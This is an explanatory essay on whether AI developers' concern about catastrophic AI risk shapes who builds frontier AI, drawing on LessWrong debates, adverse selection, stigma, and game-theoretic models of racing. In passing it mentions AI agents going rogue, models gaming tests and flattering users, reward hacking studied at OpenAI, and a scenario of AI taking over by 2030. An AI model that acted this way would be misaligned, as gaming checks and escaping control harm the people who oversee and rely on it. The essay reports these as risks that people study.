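# Does It Matter Whether AI Developers Care About AI Risk? How Researchers' Attitudes Select Who Builds AI, and With What Effect

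## What the question is and how it arose

Some people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could one day kill everyone or permanently take control from humans. Others think this is far-fetched or have never given it much thought. People disagree about whether AI's safety depends on which of these groups builds it. The disagreement is mostly among people who share the fear and have to decide what to do about their own careers.

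Suppose a woman has a degree in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. She fears a catastrophe from AI, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers her a job. If she accepts, she helps build more powerful versions of the systems she fears. If she declines, the company will probably hire someone else, who may not share her worry. People who agree with her about the danger disagree about what she should do. Some want her to accept, because they expect companies and universities to fill up with indifferent people if everyone like her stays away. Others want her to refuse, because they think her work would bring the danger closer. Still others doubt that her attitude matters much either way, because they think competition between companies and the institutions around them determine what gets built.

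An engineer in roughly her position described the problem on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI, in a comment on Nate Soares's *Request* (2023), a public appeal to those who advance AI to stop. The engineer wanted a job in AI safety, found few outside the United States, and was thinking of joining an AI company to gain skills and perhaps move to safety later. The engineer ruled out working as a research scientist on OpenAI's next model, but asked about building web interfaces at OpenAI or infrastructure at Cohere, a company with strong but not leading models, and about working for a hedge fund that invests in AI or a firm that pays to use OpenAI's models. One reply recommended work on applications of existing AI and ruled out any job at a company that advances the frontier, including work on interfaces and infrastructure. That advice permits working for the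 firm that pays OpenAI, although its payments help fund the same frontier. Another commenter, writing two years later under *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, expected that people who join a lab for the sake of safety will end up doing the dangerous work anyway, and thought it "better to reject the offer and say why".

### AI risk and the frontier labs

In this debate, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The term excludes other harms of AI, such as discriminatory algorithms, lost jobs and fraud. The worry is mainly about systems more powerful than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the whole range of mental work. *The Problem*, an essay on why such systems might be lethal, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that substantially surpasses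 humans in all capacities. It argues that ASI would probably follow soon after AI reached human-level generality.

Prominent scientists share the fear. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom *The Problem* describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Hinton has said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the existential threat above 50%. The higher estimate has no time limit, so the two may be consistent, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat any such estimate as a measurement.

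Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ some people to make their models safer and others to make them more powerful, and the graduate's offer could be for either kind of work.

### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research directly aims to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended, or to detect when they don't, and much of it is called alignment research. People who aren't worried about AI risk seldom divide the field this way. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* points out that they simply call capabilities research "AI research".

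The boundary is hard to maintain in practice, and commenters on *Request* disagreed about it. One argued that tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, also help engineers debug models and so make faster progress. A sceptic put the contribution of such research to capabilities so far at practically zero, and asked for one major advance that it had decisively influenced. Someone answered with Hyena Hierarchy, a model design meant to handle much longer texts, whose paper cites Anthropic's work on "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. The citation is evidence that ideas passed from safety research into capabilities research, but it doesn't show that the design depended on them. The person who offered the example added that its importance depended on whether the design worked as well as its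 paper claimed.

Safety research can also speed up AI development by giving other people ideas. ARC Evals, a group now called METR, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could do dangerous things on its own, and OpenAI described the tests in a document it released with the model. A commenter suspected that this description had inspired AutoGPT, a program that sets a language model to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision. The commenter guessed that the description had sped up this work by a few weeks at most, because others were already building similar programs, and thought the tests were well worth doing.

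The sceptic in the dispute over interpretability held that measurement could settle such doubts. Researchers would apply a safety technique to a model, then check whether the model improved only on safety tests or in general ability as well. This test would detect a technique that makes the model itself more capable, but not the AutoGPT route, where any gain came from what outsiders read.

Some work falls under both headings by any measure. Developers spend much of the later stage of training on getting a model to do what they want when the goal is hard to specify, such as not flattering users or gaming its tests. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commenting on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, said that most people who do this work are not thinking much about AGI safety, though he considers the work somewhat relevant to it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI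 existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work hastens catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the main danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, and that loss of control is only part of it, so a system that does exactly what its owner asks may still be a threat.

So the graduate cannot settle her question just by asking to join the safety team. Soares addresses his appeal to people who push the frontier directly and for its own sake, and he exempts alignment researchers who push it as a side effect they regret. His classification therefore depends partly on a person's reasons, which raises the question of what it means to care.

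### Belief, motive and conduct

A researcher can care about AI risk in three ways. She may believe the risk is real, she may let her concern guide which jobs she takes and which problems she works on, or she may act on it even when that means, for example, giving up salary or quarrelling with her employer. Each can occur without the others. Indifference is the absence of concern. Someone who has weighed the arguments and judges the risk to be low is not indifferent in this sense, and an indifferent engineer may still be careful.

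Lab employees' replies to *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (Ishual and Bagiński, 2025) show how far these can differ. (Ishual is the pen name of Samuel Buteau.) The post addressed people who join labs to reduce the risk while believing that the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment. It argued that they should say publicly that they would prefer a ban on AGI.

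One reply came from an OpenAI employee who works on capabilities. The employee thinks that risk from ASI is very much worth worrying about and that dangerous ASI is likely "the #1 threat to humanity", but that the chance of it killing or disempowering us in the next few decades is tiny. The employee feels good about accelerating capabilities at OpenAI because the technology will help more people. The employee opposes a general ban or pause because it would deprive people of those benefits, break promises and let computing power accumulate until the ban ended, but would happily support an advance ban on dangerous ASI alone.

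Another reader found the tiny odds surprising and asked whether they came from an expectation that ASI was far off. The employee said they mostly did, since powerful AI should come before AGI, AGI before ASI, and ASI before any ASI that could end humanity. The employee added that killing everyone on Earth is very hard, few people want to do it, and many will try to prevent it once they see what ASI is like. The employee stressed that the estimate accounts for these efforts and does not apply to a world that ignores the danger.

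This employee would count as worried about AI risk in a survey that asked for the greatest threat to humanity, but not in one that asked for the chance of catastrophe by mid-century. The motive for the work is to benefit users, and the comment mentions no personal sacrifice. The employee has plainly thought about the risk and reached a judgement, so this is not indifference. But the judgement depends on other people. If the odds are low partly because many people will act to prevent a disaster, then enough people must be concerned enough to act. The dispute is over whether the labs' own staff need to be among them.

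A capabilities researcher at Anthropic, writing in the same thread, called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless". The researcher was about 70% confident that a global moratorium on capability progress for the next few decades would be a substantial improvement. The researcher considers it harmful to speed up AI progress, but accepts that harm to give Anthropic more influence. If large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, the researcher would probably quit, but sees no sign that they do. To an outside observer the two employees are doing the same thing, since both make a frontier lab's models more capable, although only one of them does it for the sake of the speed-up. Even the Anthropic researcher's conduct gives little evidence of concern, because the researcher often voices these views inside the company and has not found it particularly damaging to do so.

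Silence is also a poor guide to what researchers believe. Nanda declined to call publicly for a ban because he thinks a ban is politically infeasible and expects that calling for one would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence at Google DeepMind. He asked readers who suspected corruption to remember that he might simply disagree. All of these people chose to comment on a forum where fear of AI is common, so their comments can't be used to estimate how many lab employees share their views.

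### Three questions that people run together

Arguments over the graduate's choice tend to mix up three questions: whether the field is losing people who are concerned about AI risk, whether who works in the field affects what it produces, and whether concerned people, if they have an effect, make the outcome safer or more dangerous.

The share of AI researchers who are concerned about risk can fall through withdrawal or dilution, which makes it hard to tell whether the field is losing them. Withdrawal means that concerned people leave AI research, or decline to enter it, because they think the work is dangerous. If warnings about a field keep out conscientious people and leave the rest, the result is adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the customers most eager to buy a policy tend to be those most likely to claim on it. Dilution can lower the concerned share without anyone leaving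 or staying away. For example, if a lab of 100 people, 40 of them concerned, hires 900 more, of whom 90 are concerned, the number of concerned staff rises from 40 to 130 while their share drops from 40% to 13%. Someone who saw only the percentages might suspect that concerned people were leaving. The count also depends on whether concern is judged by belief, motive or conduct, as the OpenAI employee's case shows.

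Even if the share has fallen, the lab may not be building anything different. Managers may make the important decisions regardless of what their staff believe. And if a concerned researcher leaves, someone else may do much the same work in much the same way. How closely a replacement's work would match is the question of replaceability, and the answer may differ a great deal between a junior engineer and the head of a research programme.

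The direction of any effect is also uncertain. A concerned researcher may insist on a test that colleagues would have skipped, but the same person's talent may bring the next model forward by a month. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, described both effects in a comment on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*. He wrote that if fewer people who care about AI risk join the leading companies, there will still be leading companies, but a smaller fraction of their staff will care. He added that those companies would presumably make less progress. Refusing to join a lab therefore affects both its caution and its speed, but that alone does not show which effect matters more.

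The argument for the graduate taking the job depends on her presence making things better. People who want her to refuse can accept that the field will be less concerned about risk without her and still think her skill would add more danger than her caution would remove. People who think competition and institutions shape the outcome would find that even an accurate count of concerned staff answers very little of the question.

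### The debate since 2023

The argument took its present form in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wrote his *Request* before the letter appeared but did not publish it until May. *Devil's Advocate*, published on 28 May and partly a reply to Soares, set out the adverse-selection objection. On 20 October *I Would Have Solved Alignment* extended the case against withdrawal to alignment research and to AI work in general.

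The post by Ishual and Bagiński, published on 19 September 2025, shifted the focus to people already working at the labs. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argued the claim in its title, moving the debate from individuals to firms. In 2026 the disagreement continued under short posts by Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher. He had already written in the September 2025 thread that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad", and that he wished the world could coordinate not to do it.

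## The case for concerned researchers staying in the field

The fullest argument for the graduate taking the job is *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an October 2023 LessWrong essay by a user called 307th. "Timelines" are estimates of how soon powerful AI will arrive. 307th complained that people who fear AI had begun to treat slowing it as a goal in itself, and that the fear of speeding it up was keeping them from useful work. 307th opposes slowdowns in which worried people stay out of the field while everyone else carries on, but does not oppose every slowdown.

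### Three ways of slowing AI

307th divides attempts to slow AI into three kinds, according to whom they affect. Government enforcement, through a law or an international ban, binds everyone within its reach, including developers who think the danger is nonsense. In voluntary coordination, labs such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic agree to pause capabilities work. In individual withdrawal, people decide for themselves not to do work that might bring powerful AI closer. The last two are optional, so the people who take part are mostly those who already worry about AI risk. Both therefore slow down the concerned and leave the rest free to continue.

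Voluntary coordination now has support inside the labs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants the leading labs to pace their model development voluntarily until the industry has safety standards. A lab whose leaders see no danger could ignore him, but he also wants governments to make coordination a priority, and they could regulate such a lab.

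*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to halt their work together, but only if an agreed condition is met. According to the proposal, the signatures would raise public and government awareness even before a halt, because each signer commits to a personal sacrifice. A joint halt could slow AI more than scattered resignations, but the signers would still be concerned researchers, so 307th's complaint would apply to them too.

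Individual withdrawal includes more than refusing capabilities jobs. 307th also objects to safety researchers who hide their results, or drop a promising idea, because it might help someone build stronger AI. The main example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. In 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Some people avoid anything connected with AI. The essay quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who called working on or funding AI capabilities "maximally bad" and also worried about applications of language models, because successful applications attract money for more capabilities research.

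### What withdrawal would cost

When writing the essay, 307th thought it likely that people who take the risk very seriously would build the first AGI, and would do so "with utmost caution". If those people leave the field, someone less careful will build it. How bad that would be depends on how hard alignment is. 307th does not expect alignment to be very hard, and thinks developers can easily train an autonomous language model to accept correction. On this view, most of the danger comes from someone building ASI without proper precautions, so the builders' attitudes matter a great deal. A reader who thinks nobody yet knows what the proper precautions are would find careful builders much less reassuring.

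Withdrawal would also leave fewer jobs for safety researchers. Labs that worry about AI risk hire people to work on it, and 307th says more qualified people want such work than can find it. The remaining safety researchers would have less computing power, less knowledge of how the leading systems work and less access to them. But one commenter argued that the best alignment research is theoretical and doesn't need large models, so people could stop capabilities work and concentrate on theory for a while. Byrnes also doubts that researchers need the newest models, but he agrees that philanthropists and others fund too little alignment research, which makes the labs' money more valuable.

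Safety results are of little use if the people building AI ignore them, and 307th expects builders with no interest in the risk not to read them. A commenter who agreed said that someone has to solve alignment, every frontier lab has to adopt the solution, and nobody else can be allowed to build an equally powerful unaligned system later. The commenter doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could do the first and was certain it could not do the rest. Indifferent builders might still adopt a safety technique if it improved their product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, improved chatbots in this way. But indifferent builders would have no such reason to adopt a technique that only made the product safer.

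Finally, 307th argues that officials take AI risk seriously largely because leading AI researchers do. As evidence, 307th notes that the Center for AI Safety put famous researchers at the top of its list of signatories, rather than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher known for his warnings about AI. If everyone who worries about the risk leaves the field, the remaining experts will tell any government that asks about a pause that it doesn't need one. Leaving would then make a government-enforced slowdown less likely, and that is the only kind that also binds unconcerned researchers.

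307th has tested this argument in another LessWrong discussion by granting the labs' critics five premises:

- theoretical work done outside the labs will solve alignment;
- every developer will use the solution once it is published;
- finding it will probably take decades;
- ASI is imminent, and the labs have brought it one to five years closer;
- the best chance of survival is a total stop.

Even then, 307th argued, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have improved the odds, because they have said in public that AI might kill everyone and the people who would otherwise lead the industry would not have. 307th called the benefit "incredibly robust", but admitted that the labs are harmful if a total stop is infeasible and the other four premises hold. Elsewhere 307th said that a total stop will not happen, so the defence of the labs works only if at least one of the other four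 premises is false. 307th thinks many of them are false, but a critic who accepts all four and agrees that a total stop will not happen has no reason to be persuaded.

### New professors of AI

One commenter disagreed with 307th about credibility, arguing that the public has more reason to trust knowledgeable people outside the labs, such as the professors Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, because lab employees' salaries depend on their companies building AGI. 307th answered that both men owe their standing to publishing capabilities research, which people who worry about AI risk now strongly discourage. In 307th's view, newly appointed AI professors will therefore "to some degree be selected for not caring about AI risk", a filter that did not exist when Russell and Bengio started out.

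Universities can end up hiring researchers who are indifferent to AI risk without preferring them. Academics usually need publications to get a post. Students who fear AI and heed the warnings publish no capabilities research, or never start a doctorate in AI, so universities hire from those who are left. According to 307th, people who worry about AI risk disapprove of publishing capabilities research even more than of working for a lab that keeps its results private.

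The claim covers only new professors and is qualified with "to some degree", and 307th gives no figures on who gets hired. The filter removes only people who both fear the risk and accept the advice to stay away. A student who fears AI but thinks the advice is mistaken can still publish, become a professor and warn governments later.

The commenter accepted that the effect could matter in principle but thought it would take decades, and expected powerful AI sooner. 307th agreed that the effect was long-term but disagreed that it needed decades, since OpenAI, founded in 2015, had raised the profile of AI risk by 2022. But OpenAI is a company, and 307th conceded that the best-known researchers had all been in the field for several decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can give little weight to the argument about professors and still worry about who works at the labs.

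Another commenter objected that expert opinion is not fixed. If many bright people publicly decide that capabilities research is a bad idea, their decision is part of expert opinion, and they can build a reputation elsewhere. This helps only if governments still treat people who have left the field, or never joined it, as experts.

### Critical mass

307th's argument assumes that AI research will continue without the people who leave. *Devil's Advocate* makes that assumption explicit by considering what happens when a warning keeps thoughtful, pro-social and conscientious people out of a field. If few people have the background to contribute, progress slows. If the field lacks a critical mass of contributors, progress may fail entirely. If it already has a critical mass, the warning produces adverse selection, because the work continues with fewer conscientious people doing it. *Devil's Advocate*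 argues that machine learning already has enough people to keep advancing towards AGI, and therefore urges thoughtful people to join the strongest teams.

The conclusion rests mainly on that premise, which the post asserts without evidence. 307th has argued for it on the grounds that many people and organisations expect enormous economic benefits from AI and do not take the risk seriously, so they would carry on even if every worried person stopped tomorrow. That is a good reason to doubt that withdrawal could stop AI, but withdrawal could still slow it. A field can have enough people to keep going and still be short of very good ones. If some of those leave because they are worried, the field becomes slower and less conscientious. How much slower depends on how easily labs can replace the people they lose.

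The argument also holds only if conscientious people can make a difference once they join an AI company. The discussion of *Devil's Advocate* allows that they should spend their time elsewhere if OpenAI is "absolutely doomed" whatever small improvements anyone makes. One commenter denied that conscientiousness helps anyone produce aligned AI. The commenter argued that it only makes people willing not to build AI, and that nobody can refuse to build AI at an AI company and keep the job. But an employee can do a good deal without refusing, such as reporting a fault that a colleague would have let pass.

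In 2026 a commenter estimated the effects of worried researchers quitting, in a discussion of Leo Gao's idea that safety employees at labs should sign a pledge limiting the work they do. The commenter expected the average replacement for a worried employee to be "a tiny bit less competent and a lot less risk-aware". If a campaign shamed AI researchers, and some of the worried ones quit while most of the others stayed, the commenter estimated that AI would slow by 1% and the field's awareness of the risk would fall by 10%.

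The commenter did not measure either figure, but used them to illustrate a belief that withdrawal loses far more in awareness than it gains in time. The figures are also in different units. If AGI were ten years away, a 1% slowdown would delay it by about five weeks, but nobody has worked out what a tenth of the field's awareness is worth. Someone who thinks that awareness among staff rarely changes what a lab does could accept both figures and still prefer the five-week delay.

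The same commenter argued that if large numbers of people had quit the field earlier, the year's incidents of AI agents going rogue would have happened about a year later, at labs "filtered hard to not care about safety". Those labs, the commenter predicted, would have disclosed and acknowledged less, covered up more, and not pushed for a pause or regulation. The commenter gave no example of a lab that concealed an incident because its staff did not care, and executives, lawyers and the people harmed also affect what becomes public. The scenario also makes a stronger case for quitting than the 1% figure does, because a year's delay would matter a lot to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time.

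The other person in this exchange wanted a society-wide push against AI, including regulation, modeled on the campaign against nuclear power. The commenter had doubts about that plan but did not object to its wider measures. They disputed only whether to discourage researchers who care about AI risk from working in the field.

### Careful companies and careless ones

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already applied similar reasoning to whole companies in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022). People who build AI and people who fear it go to the same parties, which the title likens to oil companies and Greenpeace belonging to one happy community. Alexander asked why the people who fear AI do not shame AI companies the way climate activists shame oil companies.

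He answered that shaming would do the most harm to "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders had second thoughts, or their employees complained and quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, then added a third option, China in 2048.

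Alexander told his readers that he had made these dates up, and he saw that different ones could reverse the answer. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, researchers might use the extra thirty years to develop alignment methods so thorough that even sceptics would pay attention. His argument therefore depends on both how far behind the less careful companies are and how much less careful they are.

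Alexander also thought that most AI researchers outside AI safety were neutral or positive about it, but feared that a campaign to stop their work might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. In that case the field would become less concerned even if nobody left it. A commenter on 307th's essay made a different comparison with the oil industry, saying that AI companies could use their safety departments to gain public acceptance, as oil companies do by funding carbon capture and some renewable energy.

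Alexander explained in September 2022 that he had meant his essay, also known as *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, as an overview of different opinions, but people have often cited it as a case against slowing AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a reply from the research group AI Impacts, summarised one of his reasons as the fear that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States while people elsewhere went fast. In March 2023, Alexander asked readers of *Open Thread 268* to stop using him as an authority against slowing AI and added, "I'm not against it".

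### Judging case by case

Steven Byrnes agreed with 307th about most of the drawbacks of withdrawal. He expected it to leave fewer concerned people at the labs and among prestigious AI researchers and investors, and he agreed that this affects public opinion and legislation. But he thought other considerations can outweigh each of these drawbacks. He also questioned how cautious the labs were, since it is easy to imagine companies taking far more care, and noted that experts strongly disagree about whether even the greatest possible caution would be enough.

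Byrnes therefore wants people to judge each job separately and to keep judging it after they start. He thinks someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should later ask what their work consists of and whether they are actually arguing for safety. They should also ask, "Am I being indoctrinated and socially pressured in ways that I don't endorse?" An investor in AI companies should ask what would happen without the investment and whether it brings any influence over the companies. Byrnes also decides case by case whether to publish his own research. When others must discover an idea to reach AGI, he often keeps it to himself until someone else publishes it. He calls these decisions stressful but far better than a blanket policy.

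307th replied that most people would do more good if they stopped worrying about speeding up AI and asked only how to reduce the risk. In 307th's view, fear distorts how people weigh harms and benefits. They dread making things worse more than they value making them better, and they feel responsible for what they do but not for what they fail to do. They also believe in vague harms more readily than in equally vague benefits. Byrnes answered that some actions speed AI up a great deal for almost no gain in safety, and that people can't spot those actions if they have decided in advance not to look for them.

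307th and Byrnes have identified opposite biases. 307th's applies mainly to people deciding whether to join, who may be too afraid of doing harm, while Byrnes's applies to people who have joined, whose colleagues may gradually change what they think is acceptable. Another commenter, who sided with Byrnes, suggested that people early in their careers need to worry less about accidentally advancing capabilities, because the worry could paralyse them, and should become more careful as they progress. By that advice, the graduate could take the job now but would have to examine her work more strictly as she became better at it.

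## The case for refusing to build frontier AI

People who argue for refusing lab jobs think the work itself is harmful, and that a careful person who does it well makes things worse. They disagree about which jobs to refuse and about whether refusing achieves much unless many others do the same.

### Soares's request

In *Request*, Soares called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked the people who do it to stop. He believes that if anyone builds AGI before understanding what they are doing, it will kill every human at once. He also thinks humanity must build AGI eventually, so he did not ask them to stop forever. In the meantime, he suggested, they could work out why modern AI systems perform as well as they do. He preferred that they do this in a network across several organisations, whose members would promise not to use their insights to advance the frontier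 until they understand it.

One reader replied that it is instead antisocial not to advance AI, since powerful technology could end a great deal of misery. Soares also wants AGI, so the two disagree mainly about how dangerous it would be to build it now.

Soares exempted from his request alignment researchers who advance capabilities only as a side effect they regret, though he said some of them accept trade-offs he would not. A commenter, M. Y. Zuo, objected that the exemption made the post pointless because every reader would claim it. Soares had already acknowledged that some people who simply enjoy capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment, but he thought the request was still worth making because plenty of others push the frontier openly. Another commenter told Zuo that many people consider faster AI a benefit and could easily come across a public blog post. A third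 agreed that the exemption offers "a handy rationalization" but still expected the request to have a substantial effect.

These answers show that there are people the request is meant for, but people who consider faster AI a benefit are also the least likely to be moved by Soares's fear. A worried lab employee is easier to persuade but can also more easily find an excuse not to comply. The Anthropic researcher who accepts the harm of faster AI to give Anthropic more influence has the regret Soares describes, but works on capabilities, so the exemption does not seem to apply.

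Leo Gao's pledge for safety employees rules out particular tasks, so it depends less on what people say about their motives. Gao said it would have forbidden him to work directly on improving RLHF or on the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. He said he had never done such work at OpenAI, despite many opportunities. His research on RLHF studies how models learn to score well without doing what the score was meant to reward. A critic replied that future alignment techniques will also improve capabilities, so anyone who avoids contributing to capabilities will contribute little to alignment. Gao's ally in the exchange accepted that and said he would prefer to slow both.

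The stricter position is that nobody should work at a frontier lab. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* answers "No" to every engineer who asks about joining one, on the grounds that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment.

People who refuse to build frontier AI still need jobs. One commenter on Soares's post proposed that alignment organisations hire people just to keep them out of capabilities research. Another warned that this would reward people for threatening to go into capabilities research, and preferred to support independent researchers and students. The first commenter suggested paying slightly less than the market rate, so that few people would find the threat worth making.

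### What happens to people who join to help

Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people who join a lab to help with safety end up working on capabilities. This could happen because managers reassign them, because the work drifts towards products, or because they change their minds.

Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, stressed that managers at a company under competitive pressure can tell employees to do research they never signed up for, and can fire those who refuse. Ellen repeated a second-hand report that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time preparing Gemini, Google's AI model, for launch, but could not confirm it. In a later argument about OpenAI, one commenter said he would be shocked if the company forced someone hired for alignment research into capabilities research. Another had heard of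 OpenAI staff under heavy pressure to make their safety work useful for products. Both may be right, since a researcher's work can shift toward products without a change of title or team. None of these people counted how many safety recruits ended up doing other work, so the claim that most did is only an impression.

Pay can also make it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from a nonprofit that advises on careers that do good, warns of "golden handcuffs": high salaries and pay packages that often reward staying longer keep some employees at the labs after they think they should have left. The guide also warns that social influence alone can change a newcomer's views, although it says a complete reversal is unlikely at companies that already take the risk somewhat seriously. It advises readers who join anyway to keep friends and savings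 outside the company and to be ready to quit.

Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he left partly because of bias, since it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. A critic of OpenAI described a friend who had thought hard about the job and decided it was good alignment work. A few months after quitting, the friend was aghast at concerns they had previously dismissed. The story fits the claim that labs distort judgement, but people who leave a lab also gain new colleagues and friends, who may influence them just as much.

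Even a safety researcher who still thinks clearly and does good work may help the lab in other ways. Ellen argues that visible safety work helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Critics call this safety-washing. If Ellen is right, a respected safety team can speed up AI development even if the lab's engineers can't use any of its ideas.

A commenter replied that refusing a job would barely weaken the effect, because the lab would fill it anyway and the safety-washing would continue. The commenter thought concerned people should even take capabilities jobs, since colleagues can dismiss a warning from the safety department more easily than one from an engineer.

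Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the labs. This fits the argument about legitimacy, because voters and officials might be quicker to restrict labs that looked less respectable. But if nobody restricts the labs, the refusals will leave them with worse staff. Ellen's case therefore depends on many people refusing publicly enough that outsiders notice.

### Refusing together

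Ellen thinks it is a mistake to treat the choice as purely individual. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and said why, Ellen argues, a whole community would see that it may need to start restricting the labs' work. This argument extends the objection to 307th that expert opinion is not fixed. One engineer who declines a job does not change expert opinion, but officials would find it harder to ignore several hundred able people who gave the same reason for declining.

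Collective refusal might also deter people who have no fear of AI, which would partly address the worry about adverse selection. Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that if concern about AI research became fairly widespread, it might reduce participation "beyond the set of people who are concerned". One of her examples is Victorian dress, which many people find more attractive than modern dress but hardly anyone wears in the street, because it would look odd. A stigma against AI research can similarly keep out people who don't believe warnings about AI but want the good opinion of friends and colleagues.

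One supporter of stigmatizing AI labs argued that this cannot be combined with recruiting people to work at them. In his view, ten years of trying to influence AI companies from inside had failed and regulation would probably come too slowly, so the remaining option was to use moral pressure to reduce the industry's funding and supply of talent. He thought this pressure could work only if people who fear AI stopped endorsing some jobs at labs they condemned.

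In 2026, Gao's ally wanted a campaign against AI like the one against nuclear power, which he thought had "basically worked". He hoped talented people would feel dirty about joining AI companies, giving society more time to create rules on liability for algorithms and to develop technologies that complement people or make them more intelligent.

His opponent replied that this future was nearly impossible and would not be very good if it arrived, and that campaigning for it would do harm unless the campaign succeeded completely. The opponent also feared that if everyone became aware of AI risk, governments might race and resort to sabotage instead of cooperating.

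The reply about partial success assumes that stigma mainly affects people who are already worried, and Grace disputes this. Nuclear power gives her some support, because regulation and public hostility constrain even engineers who think reactors are safe. But the comparison is a much better argument for a society-wide campaign than for a boycott by researchers. A boycott that never spread beyond people who fear AI would leave the labs with the less concerned staff that 307th predicts.

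### Was slowing AI dismissed too quickly?

Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* appeared in December 2022, a few months before the open letter calling for a pause. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had worked for years on the enormously ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet rejected attempts to slow AI as too ambitious. She had no firm view on whether any particular attempt was worthwhile, though her first guess was "probably", and she wanted people to think for a decent while before ruling out the whole range of options.

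She argued that restraint is common even where a technology is valuable. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between them. In most of her examples, though, much of the restraint came from laws or regulators. The closest precedent for researchers themselves refusing comes from work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Scientists in that field organised a moratorium on their own research and then agreed guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

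A commenter on Soares's post asked why his request would have any effect "given that China exists". Grace had tried to answer that kind of objection with simple games. In the first game, two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is an ordinary arms race.

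She then supposed that any building, by either player, carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, which costs both players ten units. The average results for one player are now as follows:

| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each player should now do what they expect the other to do, so if both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build. With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace made the payoffs up, so these thresholds are not estimates for the real world. But they show why two people who agree that a rival exists can disagree about racing if one thinks AI is much more dangerous than the other does.

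She also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival invests everything in capabilities. The other player should still invest everything in safety, even though this guarantees losing the race, because half of the safety work carries over to the rival and a fairly safe win by the rival is better than winning unsafely. Grace called her models flawed but thought them better than the intuitions that favour racing. The example depends on the rival using other people's safety work. 307th expects indifferent builders to ignore that work, which would make the argument for giving up the lead much weaker.

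### Opposing a lab from outside

Gao's ally argued that a concerned employee who resigns from a lab can put the same effort into speaking or organising against it. Arguments about resignation often overlook this and compare only the lab with and without that employee, which he called the wrong comparison. He thought the better choice depends on how "far gone" the organisation is. He believed that Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying.

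Kokotajlo worked on policy at OpenAI and left in the spring of 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI was then using financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements that barred them from criticising it or revealing that they had signed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI ended the practice and released most former employees from the agreements. If concern is judged by conduct, his refusal is strong evidence of it, because he accepted the loss before he knew that OpenAI would back down.

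He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that tries to forecast AI's future. He and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies reach AGI by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks. In 2026 he was still running the nonprofit and discussed a further project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

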